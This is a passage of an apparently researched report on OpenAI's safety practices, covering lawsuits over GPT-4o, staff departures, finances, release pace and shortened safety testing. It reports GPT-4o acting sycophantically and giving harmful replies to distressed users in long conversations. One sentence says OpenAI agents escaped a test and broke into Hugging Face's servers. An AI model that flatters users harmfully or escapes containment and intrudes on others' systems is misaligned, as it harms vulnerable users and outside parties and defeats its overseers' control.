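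The courts have so far dealt mainly with procedure. San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order re* (2026), issued by Judge Stephen Murphy on 3 February, combined twelve cases for joint handling and paused them until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that in April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let a separate suit over two deaths go ahead because the state cases would not settle all of its claims. Neither judge decided whether OpenAI was at fault.

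At a hearing in July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers expected the number of cases to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In October, Tech Justice Law and other firms sued on behalf of the family of Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15, and two adults who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. Tech Justice Law (2026) expects those cases to join the San Francisco proceeding.

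Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, as Florida had done in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states point to sycophantic models and a series of releases with too little safety testing. They also say OpenAI has not fulfilled its compute pledge, though it has until July 2027 to do so. These suits cover a much wider range of OpenAI's products and conduct than the GPT-4o cases, so a win for the states might not settle whether the May 2024 tests were adequate.

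### Whether more time would have protected users

The Raines' lawyers base their best argument about testing on figures that OpenAI published in August 2025, in the system card for a later model, GPT-5. GPT-4o handled 100 percent of single requests for self-harm instructions correctly, but its score fell to 73.5 percent in conversations with several turns. The lawyers infer that in 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with single requests. They do not establish that the two sets of requests were equally difficult, so the length of the conversations may not explain the whole drop. OpenAI had also updated GPT-4o several times since its launch, so the version it scored for the GPT-5 card may have behaved differently from the original.

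On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. It said ChatGPT might first suggest a suicide hotline but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI said it had learned this "over time" but did not say when.

Another month of the same tests in 2024 would have done little for someone like Adam Raine, because a model that passed the single-message tests could have passed many more like them. The testers needed long simulated conversations with people in distress, including teenagers, and clinicians to judge the replies. They also needed to repeat these tests after each major update, because the GPT-4o he was using in the spring of 2025 had changed since the launch.

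A rule change shortly before the 2024 launch made such a test especially important. OpenAI's earlier guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that promoted, encouraged or depicted self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced them with the first Model Spec. Under the Spec, the model should let distressed users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, but not "change or quit the conversation". The lawyers say OpenAI removed a vital protection to keep users engaged. OpenAI could reasonably have thought that a flat refusal would leave a suicidal person feeling more alone. Whatever the reason, the new rule kept the model talking in long conversations, where its safeguards were weakest, and five days was too short to study the effect.

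More testing time might also have helped indirectly, since a team with two months instead of one week can look for missing tests as well as run the ones it has ready. The 2025 update might not have needed the extra time, because staff could do a basic sycophancy test in days by presenting the model with bad plans and false beliefs and counting how often it endorsed them. OpenAI had the researchers, the written rule and a few uneasy testers, but it had not assigned anyone to turn their concerns into a test that an update had to pass.

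## Staff who left and what they said

Leike publicly criticised OpenAI on 17 May 2024, three days after he resigned. Few departing staff had done so, partly because under the company's exit agreements, criticism could cost them a lot of money.

### The exit agreements

That same day, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it. Anyone who refused, or later broke the promise, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. The agreement also forbade employees to reveal that it existed. Senator Warren's office (2024) complained in a letter to Altman that OpenAI was in effect making employees choose between their financial future and speaking out about safety.

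Altman replied on 18 May that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the clause should not have been in any document and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. Vox then published company papers from April 2023, with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. He may have signed them without noticing this, but OpenAI benefited from the threat either way. Within a week the company was telling former employees that it would not enforce the promise, and it later told senators that it had voided the clause for everyone.

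Because of the agreements, outsiders could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing before May 2024 was content or was protecting a large sum of money. This uncertainty covers the whole year in which GPT-4 was the leading model. Public complaints multiplied in the spring of 2024, but speaking also became safer then, so the timing does not show that conditions suddenly got worse.

In July 2024 anonymous whistleblowers complained about the agreements to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Senator Warren's office, they alleged that OpenAI had required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards Congress offers whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, asked the company how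 many employees had requested permission to talk to federal authorities since 2023, and how many had received it. OpenAI does not appear to have published those numbers, which would show whether the rule had silenced anyone in practice.

On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the dangers of AI don't involve breaking the law. They asked companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticise them, to set up an anonymous way of reporting risks to the board, regulators and independent experts, to tolerate open criticism, and not to punish employees who went public after other channels had failed. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.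 OpenAI said it already had an anonymous hotline, which it had opened in March.

### Six accounts

| Person | Job at OpenAI | Left | What they could see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| William Saunders | Superalignment researcher | February 2024 | Research on how models work inside; launches only from a neighbouring team |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April 2024 | Policy research and its publication; not the executives' discussions |
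| Jan Leike | Head of alignment | May 2024 | His team's requests for compute and the answers |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Advice to executives and the board |
| Rosie Campbell | AGI Readiness staff | Late 2024 | Policy work and the closing of her team |
| David Robinson | Head of transparency work on the safety team | By October 2026 | Safety reports for 12 major launches |

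The six made different complaints, though these are often grouped together as a warning that OpenAI neglects safety. Only Leike complained publicly about compute for alignment research, and only some of the six said they distrusted OpenAI's leaders.

Leike said his team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute. Kahn's anonymous sources described the same shortage on the same team in more detail. In court, Campbell questioned what OpenAI wanted compute for rather than how the company divided it. Under cross-examination about the enormous computing power OpenAI obtained through Microsoft, she agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to Piedmont Exedra.

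Senator Warren's office quoted a former employee, whom The Washington Post had identified as Saunders, describing "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He left three months before GPT-4o came out, so he was describing earlier products. His account suggests that OpenAI had rushed safety work before the squeezed week of testing in May 2024, but he did not run the launch tests and gave no dates or durations that anyone could check. He was more specific about security, telling a Senate hearing in September 2024 that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen GPT-4.

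Leike's best-known line is that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that he said this had happened over the past years. Anthropic had taken first place in model quality less than three months before he resigned, so if Leike was right, the decline in safety culture and processes began while OpenAI was clearly ahead, and a better competing model cannot have caused it.

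Kokotajlo described a similar timing. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that his worries about the culture began before the board fired Altman in November 2023. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say over what was fit to publish. Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021, testified that during her time there it became less focused on research and more focused on commercial products. None of the three said which month the change began, and people often revise their memory of a job after it ends badly. Still, all three placed at least the start of the change before OpenAI had a serious rival in model quality.

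**Trust in leaders.** Kokotajlo emailed his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", The New York Times reported. (Senator Warren's office mistakenly attributes the phrase to the open letter.) He thought Altman and Brockman had been "consolidating power" since the board crisis, but admitted to Goldman that he had no access to what was going on behind the scenes. Saunders told the Senate that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI by itself. In August 2024 the two wrote to the sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models, that OpenAI's objections did "not seem in good faith".

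Leike said he had disagreed with the leadership about OpenAI's core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2025), but he did not say he had been lied to. The best evidence that Altman misled people comes from Murati and the former directors, who dealt with him directly and testified under oath. Researchers such as Kokotajlo and Saunders add little, because they mostly saw the results of decisions rather than the conversations that led to them.

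### How many left

Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. He thought the departures were "people sort of individually giving up" rather than a coordinated walkout. Besides Sutskever and Leike, Goldman names eight others who had left, including Schulman.

OpenAI did not respond to Goldman at first, but a day later a spokesperson said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. OpenAI had given almost exactly the same statement in June in reply to the "right to warn" letter. The company did not dispute Kokotajlo's count or give its own.

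People often leave fast-growing technology companies. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that 67 percent of the people OpenAI hired were still there two years later, compared with 80 percent at Anthropic, 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 64 percent at Meta. At OpenAI's rate, about four people in a group of 30 would leave over eight months, but by Kokotajlo's count 14 did.

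The difference is large, even allowing for weaknesses in the comparison. Kokotajlo decided whom to count, and because he had left in April, he relied partly on friends who still worked there. SignalFire's figure covers employees' first two years, and some of the safety researchers had been at OpenAI longer. OpenAI had also just closed the team that employed many of them, and closing any team tends to make people leave. Even if Kokotajlo was wrong about several of the 14, the group's losses would still exceed the company's normal rate.

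Senior people outside safety also left. Murati and McGrew, who according to Kahn's sources had refused the Superalignment team's requests for compute, resigned on the same day in September 2024, along with another research executive. OpenAI's leadership was unstable that year, and not every safety researcher who left did so in protest. Kokotajlo acknowledged that he could not speak to everyone's reasons.

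Goldman noted that several leading AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought at the time that warnings about AI's threat to humanity were overblown. If they were right, OpenAI lost little of importance when these staff left. This argument is much weaker now that AI agents are capable enough to cause serious incidents. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

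### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when Brundage resigned. He wrote in his farewell post that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading developer, nor the world was ready for AGI, and that he expected OpenAI's leaders to agree. He said he was leaving to publish more freely than OpenAI's rules allowed and to be less biased, and because he felt he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought they needed to do.

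Brundage did not say that the leadership had stopped listening to him, though some readers concluded this and it is possible. He took care not to single OpenAI out from its competitors, and OpenAI said it fully supported his decision to do policy research outside industry. His complaint that OpenAI was too controlling about what its researchers could publish supports Kokotajlo's similar complaint, since the two men worked on policy from different positions.

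Campbell was on Brundage's team. According to Piedmont Exedra, OpenAI offered the team's members the chance to find other jobs at the company, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. She testified that it would be hard for OpenAI to achieve its mission without such work. The article also says she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would close both her team and Superalignment. This is wrong about Superalignment, which OpenAI had closed that May in a separate decision, five months before the one to close Brundage's team.

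In her resignation post, Campbell also mentioned a shift in the culture after many important colleagues had left, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. She thought she could do more to protect people if she worked outside the company. Her post shows how one departure can lead to others by making the job less attractive to those who share the same concerns, even if the company changes nothing else.

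OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, set up in September 2024, lasted about 17 months. TechCrunch reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded it and moved its six or seven members to other jobs. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and then left OpenAI in July 2026.

By then, OpenAI had closed three teams with long-term safety duties in less than two years. Each time, it told the staff that they could move to other teams or that it would reassign them, so the closures alone do not prove that it cut the number of people working on safety. But each closure removed a post whose holder could argue for long-term work. Mission Alignment was so small that its closure alone is weak evidence. The closures of Superalignment and AGI Readiness are better evidence, because some members of those teams said they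 could no longer do the same work at OpenAI.

### Robinson's resignation

Robinson's essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, appeared in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reported that he had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of leading models. No other named critic had such a wide view of OpenAI's launch testing. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quoted him as writing that he was already "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", which shows how few people at OpenAI in 2026 had been there before ChatGPT.

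Robinson argued that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. Altman had said in February 2023 that he would change this policy if the balance of benefit and harm shifted. Robinson was in effect saying that the balance had shifted and OpenAI had not changed its policy.

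His more original complaint was that he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely, running a nuclear reactor without a meltdown or helping a financial system grow without collapsing, according to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay. Staff were so rushed that they rarely had a chance to consider major changes. He wanted AI companies to borrow from those industries and, before building much stronger models, to learn how to ensure that a model behaves safely when nobody is watching. He thought outsiders would have to push for this.

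OpenAI could check the claim about expertise against its employees' work histories. Robinson based the claim on the people he had met, and OpenAI was a large company by 2026, so he could have missed someone. But he was in charge of the safety reports, so he would probably have met any former reactor or aviation safety engineer who had much influence on launches.

Robinson did not accuse anyone of bad faith. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him calling his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". He had no obvious grudge, which makes his essay more persuasive as a criticism of how OpenAI works. If his colleagues do mean well, replacing a few executives is also less likely to solve the problem. Less than a month earlier he was advertising for someone to edit safety reports, so he either changed his mind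 quickly or had been hoping to improve things from inside.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. OpenAI had shelved a model only weeks before, which gives the reply some support. But the reply does not address Robinson's point that a company can stop when something goes wrong and still be organised so that things regularly go wrong.

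### Three dismissals in 2026

Two days before Robinson's essay, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

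The three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, denied this in an open letter a week later. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that all of them had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit that the company had brought in to investigate the incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter said he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that he believes OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". OpenAI replied that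 the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details.

Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to brief outside investigators can still give them something he was not allowed to share. Achiam, who had left by then, did not think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but said the kind of information mattered a great deal in judging whether OpenAI was right to take such a damaging step, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Sharing facts about the break-in that METR needed for its investigation would be much easier to defend than sharing details of how to train a model, which would be a serious breach under almost any policy. OpenAI could say which kind of information was involved without revealing it.

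The researchers also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and work in ways that "until last week, were an integral part of working at OpenAI", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). This is a serious warning, but also unexpected praise from people with every reason to be angry. They were describing a company where staff had until then disagreed openly about safety, more than two years after Kokotajlo complained of a chilling effect. Both may have been right, since Kokotajlo was mostly talking about publishing research and the researchers meant debate inside the company.

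### How far to trust the accounts

People who resign and explain themselves in public are not a random sample of employees. By Kokotajlo's own count, more than half of OpenAI's AGI safety researchers were still there in August 2024, and he said some of them had moved to teams where they could continue similar work. Those who stayed may have thought conditions were acceptable or that they could do more good by staying, or they may have wanted to keep earning equity. Their silence is hard to interpret, but it should be given some weight against the resignations.

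Not everyone who left was critical. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked on OpenAI's coding agent Codex and left in 2025, wrote that safety got more attention there than outsiders might guess. He saw many people working on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and help with weapons, and less attention to theoretical ones such as AI seeking power. His account still supports the narrower complaint of Leike, Kokotajlo and Campbell, who were mainly worried about long-term research. French-Owen, who had no stake in that dispute, also noticed that OpenAI put more of its effort into current products.

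Some critics joined or founded competitors. Leike went to Anthropic within two weeks, and Schulman did the same in August. Both could benefit if customers and researchers thought less of OpenAI. But OpenAI could easily have rebutted Leike's main claims if they were false, and Altman replied that Leike was right. Kokotajlo and Brundage went into independent research and policy work, where they had no competing AI model to sell.

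Kokotajlo also took the largest known financial risk. He refused to sign the exit agreement and expected to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned, according to The New York Times. OpenAI let him keep it after the agreements became public, but he couldn't have known that when he refused. His refusal shows that he was sincere, though he could still have been wrong about what executives were thinking.

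An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, goes further and treats the departures themselves as evidence. It argues that researchers who believed AI could be deadly would leave perhaps the best place to prevent that only if OpenAI had abandoned its support for safety work. The argument is too strong. A researcher might reasonably leave a company that supports safety fairly well for one that supports it better. Leike could continue his research at Anthropic, and Brundage thought he would be more useful and less biased outside OpenAI.

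Commenters quoted by 爱范儿 were more cynical about Robinson's essay. They wanted anyone who quits an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how much equity they hold and how much they have sold. That would be a reasonable rule. Someone who has already sold most of their shares has less money to lose by speaking out, which helps explain the timing of their criticism but doesn't show whether it is true.

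The agreement among the six critics is also narrower than their number suggests. Leike and Saunders worked on the same team, as did Brundage and Campbell. Kokotajlo and Saunders signed the same open letter, and any of the six may be among the anonymous sources in news reports that seem to confirm their claims. The evidence is stronger where people from separate parts of OpenAI made the same complaint. Saunders, Robinson and the preparedness team member who spoke to the Post all described safety work struggling to keep pace with launches, though they worked on different things and Robinson spoke more than two years after the others.

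Microsoft later confirmed at least one of the critics' claims. In June 2024 Kokotajlo told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval. Microsoft denied this and then reversed itself, according to Senator Warren's office, which dates the test to 2022. When Campbell testified about the test in 2026, her account therefore had support beyond her own memory and Musk's lawyers.

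In February 2026, research scientist Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. In the same week, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic resigned, citing pressure "to set aside what matters most", and xAI also lost senior staff, according to Tech Brew (2026). Campbell conceded in court that OpenAI probably handled safety better than xAI, but that is consistent with her complaint that OpenAI fell short of its own mission.

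## OpenAI's money, hiring and product launches from 2023 to 2025

French-Owen, like several of the critics, thought OpenAI put more effort into current products than into long-term safety. The company's spending, hiring and product launches provide a partial check on that impression. The records are incomplete because OpenAI is privately owned and doesn't publish its accounts, but audited figures for 2024 and 2025 leaked in June 2026.

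### Revenue, spending and investors

OpenAI lost about $540 million in 2022 while developing ChatGPT, three people with knowledge of its finances told Woo and Efrati of The Information for *OpenAI’s Losses Doubled to $540 Million as It Developed ChatGPT*. Its revenue that year was $28 million, according to Business2Community, which also cites The Information. ChatGPT alone brought in $700 million in 2023, according to documents seen by The New York Times and quoted by Willison.

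The later figures come from audited statements seen by the blogger Ed Zitron, a harsh critic of the AI industry's finances. His article *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) lists them line by line. People familiar with the matter confirmed the main figures to the Financial Times, which published *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO*. OpenAI declined to comment. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, reserves judgement until the company publishes its own version.

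| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion | 3.5 |
| Research and development | $7.81 billion | $19.18 billion | 2.5 |
| Cost of revenue, mainly running models for customers | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion | 2.8 |
| Sales and marketing | $1.11 billion | $5.73 billion | 5.2 |
| General and administrative | $0.91 billion | $1.57 billion | 1.7 |
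| Operating loss | $8.78 billion | $20.92 billion | 2.4 |

Research was the largest cost in both years, but its share of the total fell from 63 to 56 percent while the share for sales and marketing rose from 9 to 17 percent. OpenAI lost its lead among business customers in the same period, so it may have increased sales and marketing spending in response to Anthropic. That spending included $527 million paid to Microsoft, which suggests that OpenAI counted some computing costs as sales and marketing.

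Zitron's headline refers to a different loss, the $38.5 billion attributable to OpenAI after items outside its operations. A person familiar with the accounts told the Financial Times that most of the increase was a one-off, non-cash charge of roughly $30 billion. The charge arose because accounting rules treated certain investor rights as a debt, and those rights rose in value with the company. The same person said OpenAI lost $8 billion excluding that charge and other non-cash costs. The operating loss better shows how much the company spent beyond its income.

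Investors covered the gap. By early 2023 Microsoft was aiming for a $92 billion return on its investment of roughly $13 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). Each main funding round after that was much larger than the one before.

| Round | Amount | Valuation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | $300 million | about $27 billion |
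| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion |
| March 2025 | up to $40 billion | $300 billion |
| Early 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion |

The 2023 figures come from Fortune (2023), and the 2026 figures come from Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). The last three valuations include the newly raised money.

OpenAI had enough capital to pay for far more alignment research than it did. Under the more generous reading of the 20 percent pledge, renting the promised compute would have cost about $360 million a year at 2024 prices, a third of what OpenAI spent on sales and marketing that year. Money was not the only constraint, since a company with billions in the bank can still wait months for chips, but a shortage of money cannot explain why the Superalignment team did not get the compute.

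### Counting the safety staff

OpenAI had about 770 employees when its board fired Altman in November 2023. French-Owen wrote that it had a little over 1,000 when he joined in May 2024 and more than 3,000 a year later. The public figures for safety staff are much harder to compare because each covers a different group.

| Date | Total staff | Safety staff | Who is in the safety figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
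| July 2023 | under 770 | about 20 | Superalignment team |
| July 2023 | under 770 | probably over 100 | People across many teams aligning current models, by Leike's estimate |
| May 2024 | a little over 1,000 | about 25 | Superalignment team when it closed |
| August 2024 | between 1,000 and 3,000 | about 16, down from about 30 | AGI safety researchers, by Kokotajlo's count |
| November 2024 | between 1,000 and 3,000 | over 80 | Safety Systems team, according to its departing head, Lilian Weng |
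| May 2025 | over 3,000 | no known figure | |

Safety staff made up from under 2 percent to more than 13 percent of the company, depending on the definition. Adding the rows together would count some people twice, since Kokotajlo's researchers certainly overlapped with the Superalignment team, and Leike's hundred may include people whom Weng later counted.

The trend for long-term research is clearer. If the Superalignment team had grown in line with the company, it would have had about 75 people by May 2025, but OpenAI had closed it a year earlier. French-Owen's description of many people working on abuse and self-harm suggests that work on current models was substantial, but without a count for 2025, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it kept pace with hiring.

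### Did releases speed up?

The table gives the main launches by the date on which OpenAI announced them or began making them available.

| Year | Models | Products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | GPT-4 (14 March), GPT-4 Turbo (6 November) | ChatGPT Plus subscriptions (1 February), iPhone app (18 May), ChatGPT Enterprise (28 August), custom chatbots called GPTs (6 November) |
| 2024 | GPT-4o (13 May), GPT-4o mini (18 July), o1-preview and o1-mini (12 September), o1 (5 December) | GPT Store (10 January), Advanced Voice (24 September), web search (31 October), Sora video generator (9 December) |
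| 2025 | o3-mini (31 January), GPT-4.5 (27 February), GPT-4.1 (14 April), o3 and o4-mini (16 April), o3-pro (10 June), gpt-oss (5 August), GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.1 (12 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) | Operator, which uses a web browser for the user (23 January), deep research (2 February), Codex coding agent (16 May), ChatGPT agent (17 July), Sora 2 app (30 September), Atlas browser (21 October) |

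OpenAI launched models on two dates in 2023, four in 2024 and nine in 2025. The larger increase, in 2025, came after rivals had begun taking first place in model quality. The products launched in 2023 mostly gave people new ways to reach a chatbot, but several in 2025 could act on a user's behalf, which creates more ways to do harm and gives testers more to check.

Counting launches exaggerates how much OpenAI sped up, because many of the 2025 models were minor upgrades or cheaper versions of other models. OpenAI released more models between its major numbered versions, but the time between those versions changed little. GPT-4 came 33 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4.

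### Release in stages as a safety method

OpenAI regards those intermediate releases as part of its safety work and calls the policy iterative deployment. If each model is only slightly stronger than one already in use, its faults should be limited and fairly familiar. Users find problems that testers miss, and the company can fix them before it builds something more dangerous. Governments, schools and businesses also get time to adapt. Altman argued for this policy in February 2023 and made a similar case in September 2026, when he told Fortune that "society needs to contend with these models at each level of capability" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

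Robinson replied that trial and error guarantees failures, and that these failures grow as the systems do. Brundage made a narrower criticism in March 2025, after OpenAI published an account of its safety thinking. The account presented the company's caution over GPT-2 in 2019 as part of an older approach. Brundage, who had worked on GPT-2's release, pointed out that OpenAI had put that model out in stages too, starting with the smallest version and sharing what it learned at each step. He feared the company was now treating worries as alarmist unless someone could produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

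Brundage and OpenAI agree that releasing models in stages is useful, but they disagree about what has to happen between stages. OpenAI took nine months to release all of GPT-2, a far weaker system than anything in the table. In 2025 it launched a model about every six weeks on average. Some lessons take longer than six weeks to learn, and OpenAI did not always act on those it had already learned. For example, it was slow to test GPT-4o for emotional reliance.

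Releasing a product in stages also costs a company very little, since every stage brings in customers. It counts as putting resources into safety only when the company waits before the next stage, or gives staff the time and authority to act on what they learned from the last one. According to Ma, Altman said in 2026 that OpenAI had discussed pausing at new levels of capability so that safety work could advance. Such pauses would address much of the criticism, but Altman said this after OpenAI had lost its lead.

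### Grants and pledges

In December 2023, alongside the weak-to-strong study, OpenAI also launched a $10 million grant programme for outside research on aligning superhuman AI. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, supplied part of the money. The full $10 million equals 0.13 percent of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2024.

OpenAI made its other notable grant in early 2026, when it committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research set up by the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute had started the fund in July 2025 with more than £15 million and announced its first 60 awards when OpenAI joined. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the new total of £27 million, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. That is a fifth of the fund but 0.04 percent of OpenAI's 2025 research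 spending. DIGIT, a technology news site, called the entire £27 million a rounding error compared with the sums going into faster AI development.

The comparison fairly measures OpenAI's generosity to outsiders but reveals little about the company's own research. OpenAI described the grant as a complement to its internal work, in which it says it invests "heavily", but gave no figure for that work.

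The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has promised much larger sums. These are separate from the company's spending because the Foundation funds them from its own assets, and they don't take chips or staff away from product launches.

| Announced | Who pays | Amount | Purpose | Status when announced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2023 | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt | $10 million | Research on aligning superhuman AI | Promised |
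| October 2025 | Foundation | $25 billion | Health research and "AI resilience" | Promised, with no timetable |
| December 2025 | Foundation | $40.5 million | Community organisations | Awarded |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI | $7.5 million | Alignment Project | Promised |
| March 2026 | Foundation | at least $1 billion | Health, jobs, AI resilience and communities | Promised within a year |

The $1 billion is an early part of the $25 billion, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. It equals about 5 percent of the company's 2025 research spending, but only some of it is for safety. OpenAI's AI resilience programme, run by co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, also covers preparing for biological threats. The part closest to model safety would pay for independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research, but the announcement gives no separate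 figure for model safety.

The grants the Foundation was known to have awarded were meant to help communities benefit from AI, not to fund research on making it safe. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) reported that more than 200 groups shared the first grants. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* added $9.5 million and promised another $50 million for 2026.

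OpenAI's nonprofit was tiny while the company led the market. On its 2023 tax return, the nonprofit reported $2.9 million in spending and $22.7 million in assets. Griffin (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants*, puts its 2024 grants at $7.6 million. The nonprofit later pledged $25 billion, which it can pay only out of its stake in the company, so OpenAI's commercial success may eventually fund a great deal of safety work. But it made the pledge after OpenAI had lost its lead in both business use and model quality.

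### Why nobody can compute a total

OpenAI publishes no safety budget, and none of the cost categories that Zitron reported from its audited accounts lists safety separately. Most safety spending presumably falls under research and development. In 2025, more than half of research and development spending, $10.59 billion, went to Microsoft, and Zitron thinks most of that was for training models.

Some training makes a model both safer and more useful, so even an accountant with every invoice would have to decide how much of its cost to count as safety spending, and could count all of it or none. Tests of whether a model can write malicious code also measure how well it codes, and research on false answers makes the product both better and safer.

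Assuming each of the 80 people on the Safety Systems team cost $1 million a year, the team's payroll was about 1 percent of OpenAI's research spending in 2024. This estimate leaves out compute, which could easily cost more than the staff.

A stock market filing could eventually help show how much OpenAI spends on safety. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that the company submitted one confidentially in June 2026, and no public version appears to exist. In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year, saying it would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety." Volatile markets gave him another reason to wait. When OpenAI publishes a filing, it could still combine safety with other research and development spending in a single figure.

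## Testing of the 2025 models and the revised safety rules

OpenAI launched a model about every six weeks in 2025, and some testers complained that they no longer had enough time. Eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, described the problem in the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), published on 11 April, five days before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3. They said testers had just days to assess a new model, instead of the several months they once had, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Some had less than a week for o3.

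The eight were in a good position to know testers' deadlines, so that part of the report is hard to dismiss. They may have known less about the motive. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* gives it as keeping pace with Meta, Google and xAI. According to The Digital Speaker's *OpenAI’s Safety Gamble*, insiders also pointed out that testers had taken two months to find some of GPT-4's dangers. A one-week test would have missed those dangers unless testers already knew where to look.

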